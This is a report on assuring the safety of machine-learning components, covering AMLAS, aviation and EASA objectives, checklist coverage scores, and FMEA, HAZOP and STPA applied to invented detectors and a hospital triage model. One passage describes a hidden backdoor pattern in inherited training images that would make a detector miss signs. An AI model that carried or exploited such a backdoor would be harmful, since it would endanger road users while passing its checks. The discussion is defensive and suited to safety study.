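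The number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 types of road sign and three features, which already has 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems cannot have data for every combination, so developers must instead find the missing ones and explain why the gaps do not matter. This rule is sensible, but it applies only to features on the list.

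The 2021 example includes light and heavy snow, for instance, but the 2025 list has only rain and fog. A team could collect all 1,728 combinations for stop signs without any pictures of falling snow. Snow stuck to a sign might count as hiding part of it, but that would not cover snow in the air or a white background.

AMLAS requires a report justifying the data requirements, typically based on expert review and statistical analysis. Developers must also explain why they chose relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance as the types of requirement. Few checklists require users to justify the checklist's own categories. But good evidence is hard to find. Ashmore and colleagues suggest looking for large regions of the input space that contain no examples, which works only for features that somebody has measured. In 2019, they listed measuring completeness across the operating environment as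 an open problem. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still considered it an open question how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective.

Ashmore and colleagues also separated the inputs a model should expect in normal use from those caused by faults elsewhere in the system and those crafted by an attacker. A fly on the camera lens belongs to normal use, while a cracked lens is a fault. AMLAS defines complete data in terms of the operating environment. The 2021 guidance covers sensor faults under robustness and attacks under deployment, but the deployment stage in the 2025 description does not mention attacks, so a developer who used only the later text could easily leave them out.

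Another gap can appear when developers train the model. Paterson and colleagues suggest saving time by starting from a network that an autonomous truck used for perception. Developers must record the reasons for this choice in the development log. The data requirements apply to the images the team gathers for the new detector, but the starting weights depend on the images the truck's developers used. If the truck's images contained a hidden pattern that makes the network miss a sign, checking the new images would not reveal it. Ashmore and colleagues list detecting such backdoors in data as another open problem.

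### Choosing verification tests

AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for each machine-learning safety requirement. The verification team must be sufficiently independent of the developers. It must also keep the verification data from them, because developers who saw the data could adjust the model to pass those tests. The team looks for realistic ways to make the model fail, so difficult cases can be more common in the verification data than on the road.

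For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add images at the extremes of the six features and combinations that experts know are hard for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They also increase simulated fog until the score falls below 0.90, at a level of 0.5 in their illustration. If fog on the road will never be that thick, they can argue that the detector is robust enough, but someone first has to establish how thick real fog is at a simulated level of 0.5. A mathematical proof can support the argument, but it covers only the images in the verification set.

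The 2021 guidance says the results should include an assessment of how completely the tests cover the features named in the requirements. The verification log must include a justification for the choice of tests. But the requirements, the data and many of the tests all use the same six features. If falling snow is missing from the first list, it will be missing from the others too, and checking each stage against the one before won't reveal the omission. The experts' hard cases are the best protection against this, because the experts draw on experience from outside the list.

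The 2021 guidance also gives DeepXplore's neuron coverage as an example of verification evidence, but says it is "not strictly analogous" to software coverage. An assessor should give neuron coverage little weight because of the experiments on it.

### Deployment and monitoring

In the worked example, the car's computer needs a smaller software library that stores the weights less precisely, which may make the detector worse. The team therefore repeats its verification on the real hardware. It also checks the three original safety requirements, which gives it another chance to find a mistake in the translation.

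Developers must also log the assumptions behind the model, such as the type of sensor and the inputs it will receive, and plan how to detect violations. Paterson and colleagues say this log can serve as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete. But it contains only the assumptions that somebody noticed. If the developers never recorded the camera's height, someone relying on the log would have no reason to check whether a garage has remounted the camera lower.

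### Extensions to healthcare and reinforcement learning

AMLAS focuses on supervised learning with fixed weights, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it without other safety standards. England's National Health Service has supplementary guidance for using AMLAS in healthcare. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers applied the method to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. They found the first two stages especially difficult because both sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain. To address this, they defined unsafe treatment scenarios together and worked out how the model's recommendations might contribute to them.

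The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) has since adapted AMLAS to this kind of learning. The scoping stage stays the same, including the assumption that the system's safety requirements are correct. In the data stage, plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets. Any simulator used to train the model has to meet the data requirements, so it must reproduce real physics accurately and cover the operating environment adequately.

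Imrie and colleagues use the example of a small delivery vehicle that has to cross an area containing unsafe zones. A hazard analysis found a substantial risk to the cargo if the vehicle spent about 20 time steps or more in such zones *cumulatively*. The resulting requirement says the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps". Read literally, this would allow 19 steps in one zone followed by 19 in another. They judged that the requirements needed no further translation because the model controls the whole vehicle. That removes one step where meaning can get lost, but "cumulatively" had already been lost when the requirement was written.

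### General-purpose models and agents

Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is mainly for traditional components such as image classifiers, not for generative AI such as large language models, so it would be unfair to count a poor fit with such models as a defect. But someone may still use the list for them, so it is worth checking which of its assumptions would fail.

Suppose a hospital buys access to a general-purpose language model and sets it up as an agent that reads patients' notes, messages staff and drafts prescriptions.

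| What AMLAS takes as given | Stop-sign detector | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard analysis covers the component's possible contributions to harm | The output is a box and a label, so engineers can list the ways it can be wrong | The output can be any text, or any series of actions that the agent's tools allow |
| The component has a fixed boundary | Images go in and detections come out | The boundary moves whenever somebody connects another tool |
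| Developers know the operating context | Engineers can describe the roads and weather | The hospital can describe its wards, but the supplier trained the model for many other uses |
| Requirements come before data | The team specifies its images and then collects them | The supplier chose the data before the hospital wrote any requirements |
| Verification data are new to the model | The verification team keeps its images secret | The training text may include published test questions |

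The hospital could still use much of AMLAS. It could restrict the agent to a few tools, write requirements such as "never draft a dose above the recorded limit", collect secret test cases from its own wards and monitor the results. But it would have almost nothing to support the claims about data and learning, because the supplier holds that evidence, if it exists. The supplier can document the training but doesn't know which hospital will use the model or what hazards will arise there. If each wrote its own half of the safety case, both halves could be complete by AMLAS's criteria and still miss a harmful interaction between the model and the prescribing software.

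Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, similarly warn that the complex development of general-purpose systems can exceed the "context-specific bounds" of established assurance methods. They write for engineers who want to build closed-source models into safety-critical systems, and they start from York's whole-system safety case rather than from AMLAS alone. The whole-system level seems right for the hospital, where the most serious hazards may come from how people and software use the model's answers.

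### Causal models and the remaining gaps

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse why safety arguments for autonomous AI systems fall short of those for conventional ones in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They look for the causes of uncertainty in the arguments, then for extensions to existing methods that would reduce it. Hawkins and colleagues, citing earlier work by Burton and others, call one such cause a "semantic gap". When a machine takes over a complex decision from a person, much of what people want from that decision has never been written down, and in an open environment it is very hard to write a credible set of requirements, let alone a complete one.

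Causal models could make some claims of completeness more rigorous. Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues propose a formal model of the conditions in which a system can operate safely, covering its environment, context and internal state, in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (2026). A structural causal model describes how each variable depends on its direct causes. Their model combines these dependencies with fixed constraints and probabilities, so that engineers can systematically trace hazards and carry requirements through the system.

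The stop-sign detector shows how this might help. Let D be whether the detector finds a sign, X the levels of the six listed features and S whether snow is falling. Someone who thinks the list needs no separate entry for snow could draw a causal model in which snow affects detection only through the listed features, for example by hiding part of the sign or dimming the light. If the model is right, and nothing else connects snow with detection, then

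P(D | X, S) = P(D | X)

Among images with the same levels of all six features, the detector should be as likely to find a sign with falling snow as without it. This turns the vague claim that six features are enough into one that engineers can test with data. Suppose that, among such images, the detector finds 98 per cent of signs without falling snow and 91 per cent with it. If there are enough images to rule out chance, the model is wrong and the list probably needs another feature.

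The test needs images labelled for snow, so someone must already suspect that snow matters. The calculation can't directly reveal a cause that the model omits and nobody has recorded, although unexplained failures may offer a clue. The University of York, describing Zou's research, raises the question of how anyone can know that an AI system's internal model of the world is adequate for safety assurance. The same doubt applies to a causal model drawn by engineers. Burton and colleagues claim only that their extensions, if combined in one framework, "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

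## Scoring one checklist against another

Anyone comparing the 2021 and 2025 descriptions of AMLAS can see within minutes that the later one omits snow, which the earlier one includes. Comparing lists takes little work because it needs no trained model or test data, and it yields a percentage that a manager or regulator can quote. How well that percentage measures completeness depends on how the analyst matches the items and where the second list came from.

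### The coverage score

The analyst chooses one list as the reference and takes its items in turn. For each item, the analyst searches the other list, the candidate, for an objective that addresses it, and records a full match, a partial match or no match. The coverage score is the share of the reference's items that the candidate also addresses:

coverage = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here n is the number of items in the reference. Each m is 1 for a full match, 0 for no match, and a value in between, such as ½, for a partial match.

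Two short invented lists for the runway-sign reader show how this works. The reference has five items:

| Reference | Closest objective in the candidate | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements state how often the reader may miss a sign and which signs it must never miss | The requirements set a maximum rate of missed signs | Partial |
| 2. The images represent all the conditions of use | The images include several airports and kinds of weather | Partial |
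| 3. A second person checks the labels | None | None |
| 4. The developers never see the final test images | The test team keeps the final test images secret from the developers | Full |
| 5. Somebody watches for changes in the inputs during use | None | None |

The candidate also has a fourth objective, that a sticker on a sign must not make the reader miss it.

The candidate scores 20 per cent (1 out of 5) if partial matches count as zero, 40 per cent if they count as half, and 60 per cent if they count in full.

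The score also depends on how finely the items are divided. If an editor splits item 4 into three rules, which forbid developers from using the final test images for training, for choosing between models and for setting the alert threshold, the candidate's rule about secrecy covers all three. If the editor instead splits item 5 into watching for new sign designs, camera changes and unfamiliar weather, the candidate covers none of them.

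| Value of a partial match | Original reference | Item 4 split | Item 5 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 = 20% | 3/7 = 43% | 1/7 = 14% |
| ½ | 2/5 = 40% | 4/7 = 57% | 2/7 = 29% |
| 1 | 3/5 = 60% | 5/7 = 71% | 3/7 = 43% |

The score ranges from 14 to 71 per cent, although the substance of both lists stays the same. Weighting each item by the harm it prevents would reduce the effect of splitting items, but the score would then depend on the weights.

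None of these scores reflects the candidate's objective about stickers. To find it, the analyst has to swap the lists and score the five-item standard against the candidate. The standard scores 75 per cent because it fully covers the candidate's first three objectives but has a gap where the sticker objective should be.

The unmatched items are usually more useful than the percentage matched, because a reviewer can decide whether the list needs each one. Analysts should therefore publish the matches item by item. It also helps to have two people match the items separately, since their disagreements will show which items are too vague to compare.

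### Seven documents against the aviation draft

Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, used this method on aviation's new standard for machine learning. Their reference was the list of learning assurance objectives in the draft, which was then called AS6983 and is now ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. They compared it with seven documents:

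- EASA's concept paper on AI;
- a white paper on machine learning in certified systems from DEEL, a research project on dependable and explainable learning;
- a report by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an aviation research group;
- AMLAS;
- a certification standard for AI processes from LNE, the French national testing laboratory;
- UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles;
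- the survey of the machine-learning lifecycle by Ashmore and colleagues.

Kaakai and colleagues examined the objectives in each document and the means it offers for meeting them. They defined a coverage criterion, and only three of the seven documents exceeded 50 per cent on it.

This doesn't show that the other four are poor. UL 4600 deals with whole vehicles, and the lifecycle survey was never meant as a standard, so neither had much reason to match an aviation committee's list item for item. Whether a candidate reaches the 50 per cent line can also depend on how the analyst treats partial matches, as it does in the invented example.

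The result does show that in 2022 there was little consensus on what a list of learning objectives should contain. That is a good reason to read the other documents closely, but a weaker reason to trust the draft, which had an advantage because it was the reference.

Kaakai and colleagues planned to update the draft's objectives and improve the means of meeting them, "to approach a coverage score of 100%". A copy of the reference would score 100 per cent, so the target was presumably also about how well the draft explains what developers should do. A full score would still mean only that the draft agreed with the committee's own baseline. Covering a failure class the committee had forgotten would not raise a document's score.

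### What the draft leaves out

The reference has also kept changing. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation for the US aviation regulator, reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot that ended in April 2025. The comments may have led to new objectives or only to better wording, but a score calculated in 2022 is weak evidence of how well a document agrees with the final list.

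The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It will exclude information security and human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in separate reports. EUROCAE also plans a gap analysis for reinforcement learning in June 2027. A second edition should add reinforcement learning and other techniques.

These limits are sensible for a committee that has been at work since 2019 and has yet to publish its standard, but a score quoted without them can mislead. A document could match every objective in the draft and still have nothing on stickers that fool a sign-reading system or on pilots who trust the system too much. EASA's concept paper has whole sections on information security and human factors, but these would not raise its score against a reference with this scope.

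Using one checklist as a reference also means adopting its compilers' general view of safety. The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On that view, the stop-sign detector that never finds badly faded signs may look acceptable, and it would probably also look acceptable under another list written from the same viewpoint.

### EASA's objectives from Issue 02 to Proposed Issue 03

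EASA's concept papers show how one list changes as its scope grows. The first, in December 2021, covered machine learning that assists people, which EASA calls Level 1. Issue 02, published in 2024, added Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team. According to its foreword, Issue 02 covers only an initial set of techniques, and EASA accepts no liability for its completeness.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 (advanced automation), where the human user may be far away or absent. It is the last concept paper under EASA's current plan.

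EASA is also preparing binding rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026. A second proposal will apply those standards to particular areas of aviation.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) traces several objectives from Issue 02 to the new draft. In the objectives' codes, LM stands for learning management and IMP for implementation. The letters at the front of the new codes appear to mark the techniques each objective covers: S for supervised learning, U for unsupervised, R for reinforcement and K for knowledge-based AI.

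| Issue 02 | Proposed Issue 03 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04, bounds on how well the model will handle new inputs | S-LM-06 and SU-LM-14 | Split into an estimate made in advance and a check made afterwards |
| LM-10, checking the trained model against its requirements | SU-LM-11 | Almost the same wording |
| IMP-11, the same check on the model as installed | SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 | Covered by two objectives |
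| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | SU-IMP-07 | Merged |
| LM-09, LM-12, LM-13 and LM-14 | SU-LM-10, SU-LM-12, SU-LM-13 and SU-LM-14 | Carried over |
| LM-16 and IMP-12, completeness | SUR-DA-14 and SURK-DA-15 | Moved to objectives that seem to cover more techniques |

Eleven old objectives correspond to ten new ones, although the amount of work they require may hardly have changed. Counting the objectives in these rows is therefore a poor way to compare the two issues.

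The split of LM-04 does matter, for example in the system that Christensen and colleagues built to advise pilots how to avoid a collision. The correct advice for each situation is in a table too large for the computers on aircraft, so a neural network learns to reproduce the table, and a much smaller lookup table stores every case that the network gets wrong. For the horizontal version, the network and lookup table together use less than 5 megabytes. Because the developers tested every entry, the system matches the original table 100 per cent of the time.

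Under Issue 02, Christensen and colleagues could argue that this exhaustive check satisfied LM-04. The new draft splits LM-04's two demands into separate objectives. The exhaustive check satisfies the objective for a check made afterwards, but the usual statistical methods are still too loose to give a large network the estimate that S-LM-06 requires in advance. Christensen and colleagues call the split advantageous for their design because the part they can meet is now a separate objective. The split also helps someone judging completeness, because a developer can no longer meet the easier demand and claim to have satisfied both.

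Their system also shows that perfect agreement with a reference is evidence only about the conditions the reference covers. The horizontal version's table assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the full specification covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. The system agrees completely with the table, but this agreement provides no evidence about any other speed. Christensen and colleagues present the system as a demonstration on a simplified problem and don't claim that it covers the full specification.

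The mapping also misses any objective for reinforcement learning that EASA wrote from scratch, because it starts from the old objectives and follows each to its new place. To find those, an analyst has to start from Proposed Issue 03 and look for objectives with no predecessor in Issue 02. Those are the ones to read first for anyone who modelled their own list on Issue 02.

### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives

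The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network based in Britain, publishes *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, known by its number, SCSC-153B. A working group compiled it without taking a single older standard as its source. It considered autonomous systems at three levels:

- the computation, such as a network that classifies images, where the main aim is to prevent faults;
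- the architecture around it, such as checks on the sensors, where the aim is to tolerate faults;
- the whole platform, such as a car, where the aim is to define what it should and should not do.

The group then looked at each level from several angles, including hardware, adaptation and people, and wrote objectives for each.

The group tested the result by comparing it with other documents. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2020) had already compared the previous edition with UL 4600, the OECD's principles on AI and a body of knowledge from the University of York, and drew "increased confidence" from the comparisons. The 2022 edition adds mappings to AMLAS and to ALTAI, the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI.

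Applying the list to real projects had more effect on the objectives. Based on that experience, the group reworded objective PLT1-2 to read "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined." This clarification made the next objective, PLT1-3, unnecessary, so the group removed it. The summary of changes mentions no objective added because of the new mappings.

A coverage score would have been unlikely to expose PLT1-3 as redundant. A redundant objective can match an item in another list as easily as a necessary one can, and it then counts twice. People who have to produce evidence for both objectives are much more likely to notice that they are repeating work.

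Widening the scope also exposed an assumption in ARC1-2, which used to refer to "training, test and verification data" and so implied learning from labelled examples. A system that learns by trial and error may have no such data sets, so the objective now reads "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." The researchers who adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning similarly had to replace its three data sets with plans. An analyst comparing the old ARC1-2 with the original AMLAS would have seen a good match, even though both needed rewriting for the same reason.

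The mapping to AMLAS therefore gives modest support to both lists. The club considers the theoretical case for its own objectives much stronger than the practical one, and it doesn't yet regard them as "proven through use", even after several projects. It also leaves general safety engineering and staff competence to other documents. EASA's concept paper has a section on competence, so the club's list would lose marks against EASA's for a topic the club left out on purpose.

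### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT made a much larger comparison in the AI Risk Repository, first published in 2024. It concerns risks rather than assurance objectives, but the method is the same. They systematically searched the research literature for classifications of AI risk, asked experts for others, and extracted 777 risks from the resulting 43 sources. They then sorted the risks into an existing classification, revising its categories until the risks fitted. The final version has seven domains, such as privacy and security, divided into 23 subdomains.

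The average source mentioned 34 per cent of the 23 subdomains, or about eight, and the broadest mentioned about 70 per cent. The subdomains most often left out included the welfare and rights of AI systems, competitive pressure between developers, and the pollution of the information ecosystem, which only 12 per cent of sources mentioned.

This reference is better than a single committee's draft because its contents don't reflect only one group's priorities. A list compiled from one or two well-known sources will probably miss most of the categories that other researchers consider important. But a low score may also reflect a narrow purpose, since a paper on the risks of language models doesn't need to cover autonomous weapons.

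Together, the sources cover every subdomain, but only because the researchers derived the subdomains from the sources. A risk missing from all 43 would have no subdomain, and no source would score lower for omitting it. In 2025, the researchers added a subdomain for risks from several AI systems interacting. A source that covered 8 of the original 23 subdomains (35 per cent) and did not mention such interactions now covers 8 of 24 (33 per cent). Its score fell because the reference had been incomplete, which no one could have detected from the scores before the update.

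### Lists with a common ancestor

Agreement between two lists is evidence of completeness only if their compilers could easily have disagreed. Suppose two committees work separately, and each overlooks one failure class in five at random. Each list will then cover about 80 per cent of the other, and together they will cover 96 per cent of all failure classes. If the second committee instead copies the first, the coverage score rises to 100 per cent but the two lists together cover only 80 per cent of all failure classes, so an assessor who looked only at the scores would prefer the less complete pair.

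Nobody knows how often real committees overlook things, and few of them copy a whole list. But partial copying is normal, because good compilers read earlier work. The seven documents that Kaakai and colleagues compared are related to one another and to the reference in several ways:

- AMLAS took the survey by Ashmore and colleagues as its initial basis, so two of the seven are parent and child.
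- EASA planned to complete its advice on meeting its objectives partly from the progress of the committee that wrote the reference, and aviation authorities contribute to that committee.
- EUROCAE lists an AVSI employee as the committee's document editor, and AVSI produced another of the seven.
- Kaakai, the study's lead author, is one of the committee's chairs.

None of this is improper, since few people are expert in certifying machine learning in aircraft and they can be expected to work together. But agreement among these seven documents is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently. Statisticians can sometimes correct for such dependence, but they need some measure of how strong it is.

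The links can also be indirect. EASA adapted the questions in ALTAI for aviation and printed them as an annex to Issue 02, while the Safety-Critical Systems Club mapped ALTAI to its own objectives. If EASA's list and the club's agreed about human oversight, part of that agreement might come from ALTAI. Both lists could also omit something because ALTAI omits it.

This problem affects disagreements between lists much less. If one of two related lists has an objective that the other lacks, that objective is worth considering however the lists are related, because someone who knew much of the same material thought it worth adding. Comparison is therefore better for finding omissions than for showing that none remain.

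### Choosing an independent reference

Some signs of dependence between checklists, such as shared contributors and citations, are easy to check. Shared peculiarities are also evidence. Scholars who trace the descent of manuscripts look for shared copying errors, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake separately. Similarly, if another list had contained a counterpart to the redundant PLT1-3, an analyst would have had good reason to suspect a common source. A shared requirement for representative data is not evidence of a common source, because any competent group would include one.

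A list's sources probably matter more than who wrote it. Two committees with no members in common may still work from the same research papers and older standards. A reference drawn from accident reports, or from the experience of people who maintain the equipment, is more likely to contain something new. The analyst should also finalize the reference before comparing the lists. If its compilers revise it while reading the candidate, the two lists will converge, and the score will rise without anyone learning more about the failures.

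An analyst can also test a reference against known classes of failure. For the runway-sign reader, one such class is when a model works on simulated signs but fails on real ones. If the proposed reference has no objective that would catch this, a high score against it would not show that a checklist covers this failure, and the reference may have other similar gaps.

Lists from distant fields are more independent of the candidate checklist, but they contain many items that don't apply to it. Most of the MIT repository's entries on misinformation would be irrelevant to a device that reads signs to a pilot, so scoring the device's checklist against the whole repository would be meaningless. The analyst has to decide which items apply before looking at the candidate, because it is tempting to call an item irrelevant after finding that it is missing.

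## Deriving hazards afresh from a model of the system

A reference list of hazards is most independent of older checklists if its compilers don't look at any while writing it. They can describe the system in a diagram or list, which engineers call a system model, and work out how each element could contribute to harm. They open the checklist only after this, to look for an objective that addresses each hazard. If no objective addresses a hazard, the checklist may need a new one.

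Engineers in other industries have derived hazards from system models for decades. Their best-known methods differ mainly in whether analysts examine the system's parts, the flows between those parts, or the decisions that control them.

### A hospital triage system

An invented example shows how the methods work. A hospital's emergency department uses a trained model to help decide who sees a doctor first. When a patient arrives, a nurse enters the symptoms and vital signs, and the model rates the patient "urgent" or "not urgent". The nurse can overrule the rating. Patients rated urgent see a doctor at once. The others wait, and many go home after a brief check.

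Every month, a data team collects the hospital's records and labels each past patient as urgent or not, according to what the records say happened. It then retrains the model and releases the new version to the department. The diagram of this system has four flows:

- patient details, from the nurse to the model;
- ratings, from the model to the nurse;
- outcomes, from the hospital's records to the data team;
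- new versions, from the data team to the department.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s. Analysts list the parts of a system or the steps of a process and ask how each could fail. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible failures of each step into four types: the step doesn't work at all, works only partly, does too much, or does something unintended.

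For each failure, the analysts record the effect, the cause and any means of detection. They then score its severity, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. In the triage system, a team might give "a serious case gets the label 'not urgent'" a 9 for severity, a 3 for likelihood and an 8 for difficulty of detection, which makes 216. A crash of the computer that runs the model might get 6 × 4 × 1 = 24, with a 1 for difficulty of detection because everyone would notice it immediately. The team would therefore deal with the wrong labels first.

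Such scores can vary a lot between people. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British centre. For 17 of the 34 failures on the first list, staff differed by more than 5 points on severity, likelihood or detection. The list of failures is more useful than the scores for judging a checklist, because even a failure with a low score needs either an objective or a reason for leaving it out.

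FMEA works best when harm begins with a part that fails, and is weaker when harm arises even though every part works as intended. For example, if the data team labels patients exactly as misleading records describe them, an analyst may reasonably conclude that the labelling step has not failed.

### HAZOP

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the early 1970s. A team with varied expertise applies a fixed set of guidewords to each part or flow of the system. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, where the guidewords "too much" prompt the team to consider what happens if too much flows through it. The team therefore looks for departures from what the designers intended, whether or not anything has broken.

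The usual guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Applying all seven to the four flows of the triage system gives 28 combinations. Some may make no sense, but the team has to consider each one before rejecting it. Five of the results might be:

| Flow | Guideword | What happens | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient details | No | The nurse has no time to measure blood pressure, and the model treats the blank as normal | A patient in shock waits |
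| Ratings | More | The model rates half of all patients urgent | Nurses stop taking urgent ratings seriously |
| Outcomes | Part of | The night shift keeps paper notes, so the data team gets only daytime records | The model works badly at night |
| Outcomes | Other than | The records show what care patients received, which is not always the care they needed | The new version repeats the old one's mistakes |
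| New versions | As well as | Some computers still run the old version alongside the new one | Two nurses get different ratings for the same patient |

A guideword such as "other than" prompts the team to consider that outcomes might differ from what the designers intended, but somebody still has to work out how. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the results depend heavily on the analysts' ability and on how well they work together. There can also be too many combinations to consider properly in the time available.

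### STPA

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued in the early 2000s that safety depends on how people, technology and organisations interact. A system can be unsafe even if each part would pass its own inspection. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps, which look like this for the triage system:

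1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is the loss of anything that the people involved value. Here, the main loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm because treatment came too late. The corresponding hazard is that a patient who needs urgent care is waiting or has gone home.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what controls each process, the actions they take and the feedback they receive. The data team controls the model by releasing new versions, and its feedback is the model's performance on past patients.
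3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each action and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.
4. **Find the causes.** For each unsafe action, the analysts look for reasons why it might happen, such as missing feedback or a controller's mistaken beliefs about the process.

In the third step, the data team's work on a new version might give these results:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
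|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The team releases no new version, although a new illness has changed what urgent patients look like |
| Somebody takes the action when it is unsafe | The team releases a version that misses many urgent patients |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The team releases a version before telling nurses that it rates chest pain differently |
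| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The team ends a trial of the new version before the first busy weekend |

In the fourth step, the analysts ask why a careful team would release a version that misses many urgent patients. One answer is that the team believes the version is good. Suppose 100 patients with unusual heart attack symptoms arrive over a year, and all need urgent care. The model rates 80 urgent and 20 not urgent. Of those 20, five collapse in the waiting room, and the hospital records their heart attacks. The other 15 go home, and their records mention only a minor complaint because nobody ran the right tests.

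The data team therefore sees 85 urgent patients, of whom the model missed five, and calculates a miss rate of 6 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. Retraining makes the problem worse, because the next version learns from the 15 wrong labels that these symptoms are not urgent. If a better version rated all 100 patients urgent, the team would count 15 of its correct ratings as false alarms.

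HAZOP had already suggested that the records might show something other than what patients needed. STPA also shows why the team wouldn't notice. The control structure has no feedback from patients who went home, so the team can stay wrong about the model for years.

Rismani and colleagues identified a related hazard when they analysed a Dutch hospital's project to develop a model that would warn doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies before anyone suspected it. The training data might contain clinical features that were there only because a doctor already suspected the infection. A model could then learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion instead of the illness. It might score well on old records but give its warning too late to help.

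### Matching the hazards to a checklist

The hospital's team now opens its checklist. Suppose it contains six objectives, which resemble objectives in the published lists:

1. The model handles missing and impossible inputs safely.
2. The requirements limit false alarms as well as missed patients.
3. The training data represent every group of patients.
4. A second person checks the labels against the hospital's records.
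5. Each new version misses at most 10 per cent of urgent patients in every group, in a test on records that the developers have never seen.
6. The department runs only the approved version.

| Hazard from the HAZOP | Objective that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The model treats a missing blood pressure as normal | 1 |
| The model rates too many patients urgent | 2 |
| The data team gets only daytime records | 3 |
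| The records show the care patients received, which is not always the care they needed | None |
| Some computers still run the old version | 6 |

Objectives 3, 4 and 5 don't catch the misleading records, because all three checks rely on records that the model's own ratings helped to create. The training data include patients with unusual symptoms, the labels agree with the records, and the measured miss rate of 6 per cent is below the limit, so the system meets all three objectives. Keeping the test records secret from the developers doesn't help, because those records contain the same mistakes.

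The team could add an objective requiring developers to check the outcomes of patients rated "not urgent" against a source outside the hospital, such as other hospitals' emergency admissions over the following week. This objective has no counterpart in standards for conventional software, because an ordinary program doesn't learn from the results of its own decisions. A strict assessor might prefer to rewrite objective 4 so that the second person checks the labels against what happened to the patients. Either change would work, but the hospital would have had little reason to make it without the analysis.

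The STPA results need the same treatment. No objective on this list covers the release that surprises the nurses either, although the hospital's general rules on staff training may. An unmatched hazard is therefore a reason to look further, and the team may find that another document already deals with it.

### A HAZOP for computer vision

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did a much larger study of this kind in *CV-HAZOP*. They wanted a list of situations difficult for any computer vision system, so that developers could check whether their test images included them.

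They began with a general diagram of how information reaches such a system. Light leaves a source, passes through air or another medium, strikes objects and enters a camera, and an algorithm then processes the image. They divided this path into seven locations and described each with parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. They applied 17 guidewords to each of the 52 parameters, making 884 combinations. At least three people worked through each location separately before comparing their results. After a year, they had 947 entries. For example, the guideword "no" applied to the texture of an object gives a uniform surface, such as a blank wall, on which an algorithm can't match points between two images.

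Six experts then used the list to examine test data for stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras. They judged that 552 of the entries didn't apply and that they couldn't decide on another 106 from the test data alone. They searched three widely used datasets for the remaining 289:

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
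| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even the best dataset contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. KITTI had more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards, so collecting more images of similar scenes is an inefficient way to cover the missing hazards.

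Zendel and colleagues also ran six algorithms on the three datasets. In all 18 comparisons, the error rate was higher in the areas that experts had marked as hazardous than over the whole image, by 5 to 123 per cent. Randomly placed areas of similar size had about the same error rates as whole images, so the size of the marked areas doesn't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the listed hazards are real problems, but we can't infer from it how many hazards are missing from the list.

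A follow-up study found that analysts could read the same general entry in very different ways. In response, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, wrote a list specifically for stereo vision. They started with about 750 entries, kept 350 for discussion and ended with 117 after making them more precise and merging duplicates. Five groups of datasets together contained 48 of the 117, and 50 were missing from all five. The missing situations, which test designers can act on immediately, included dried mud on one lens, a cracked lens and one camera slightly out of focus.

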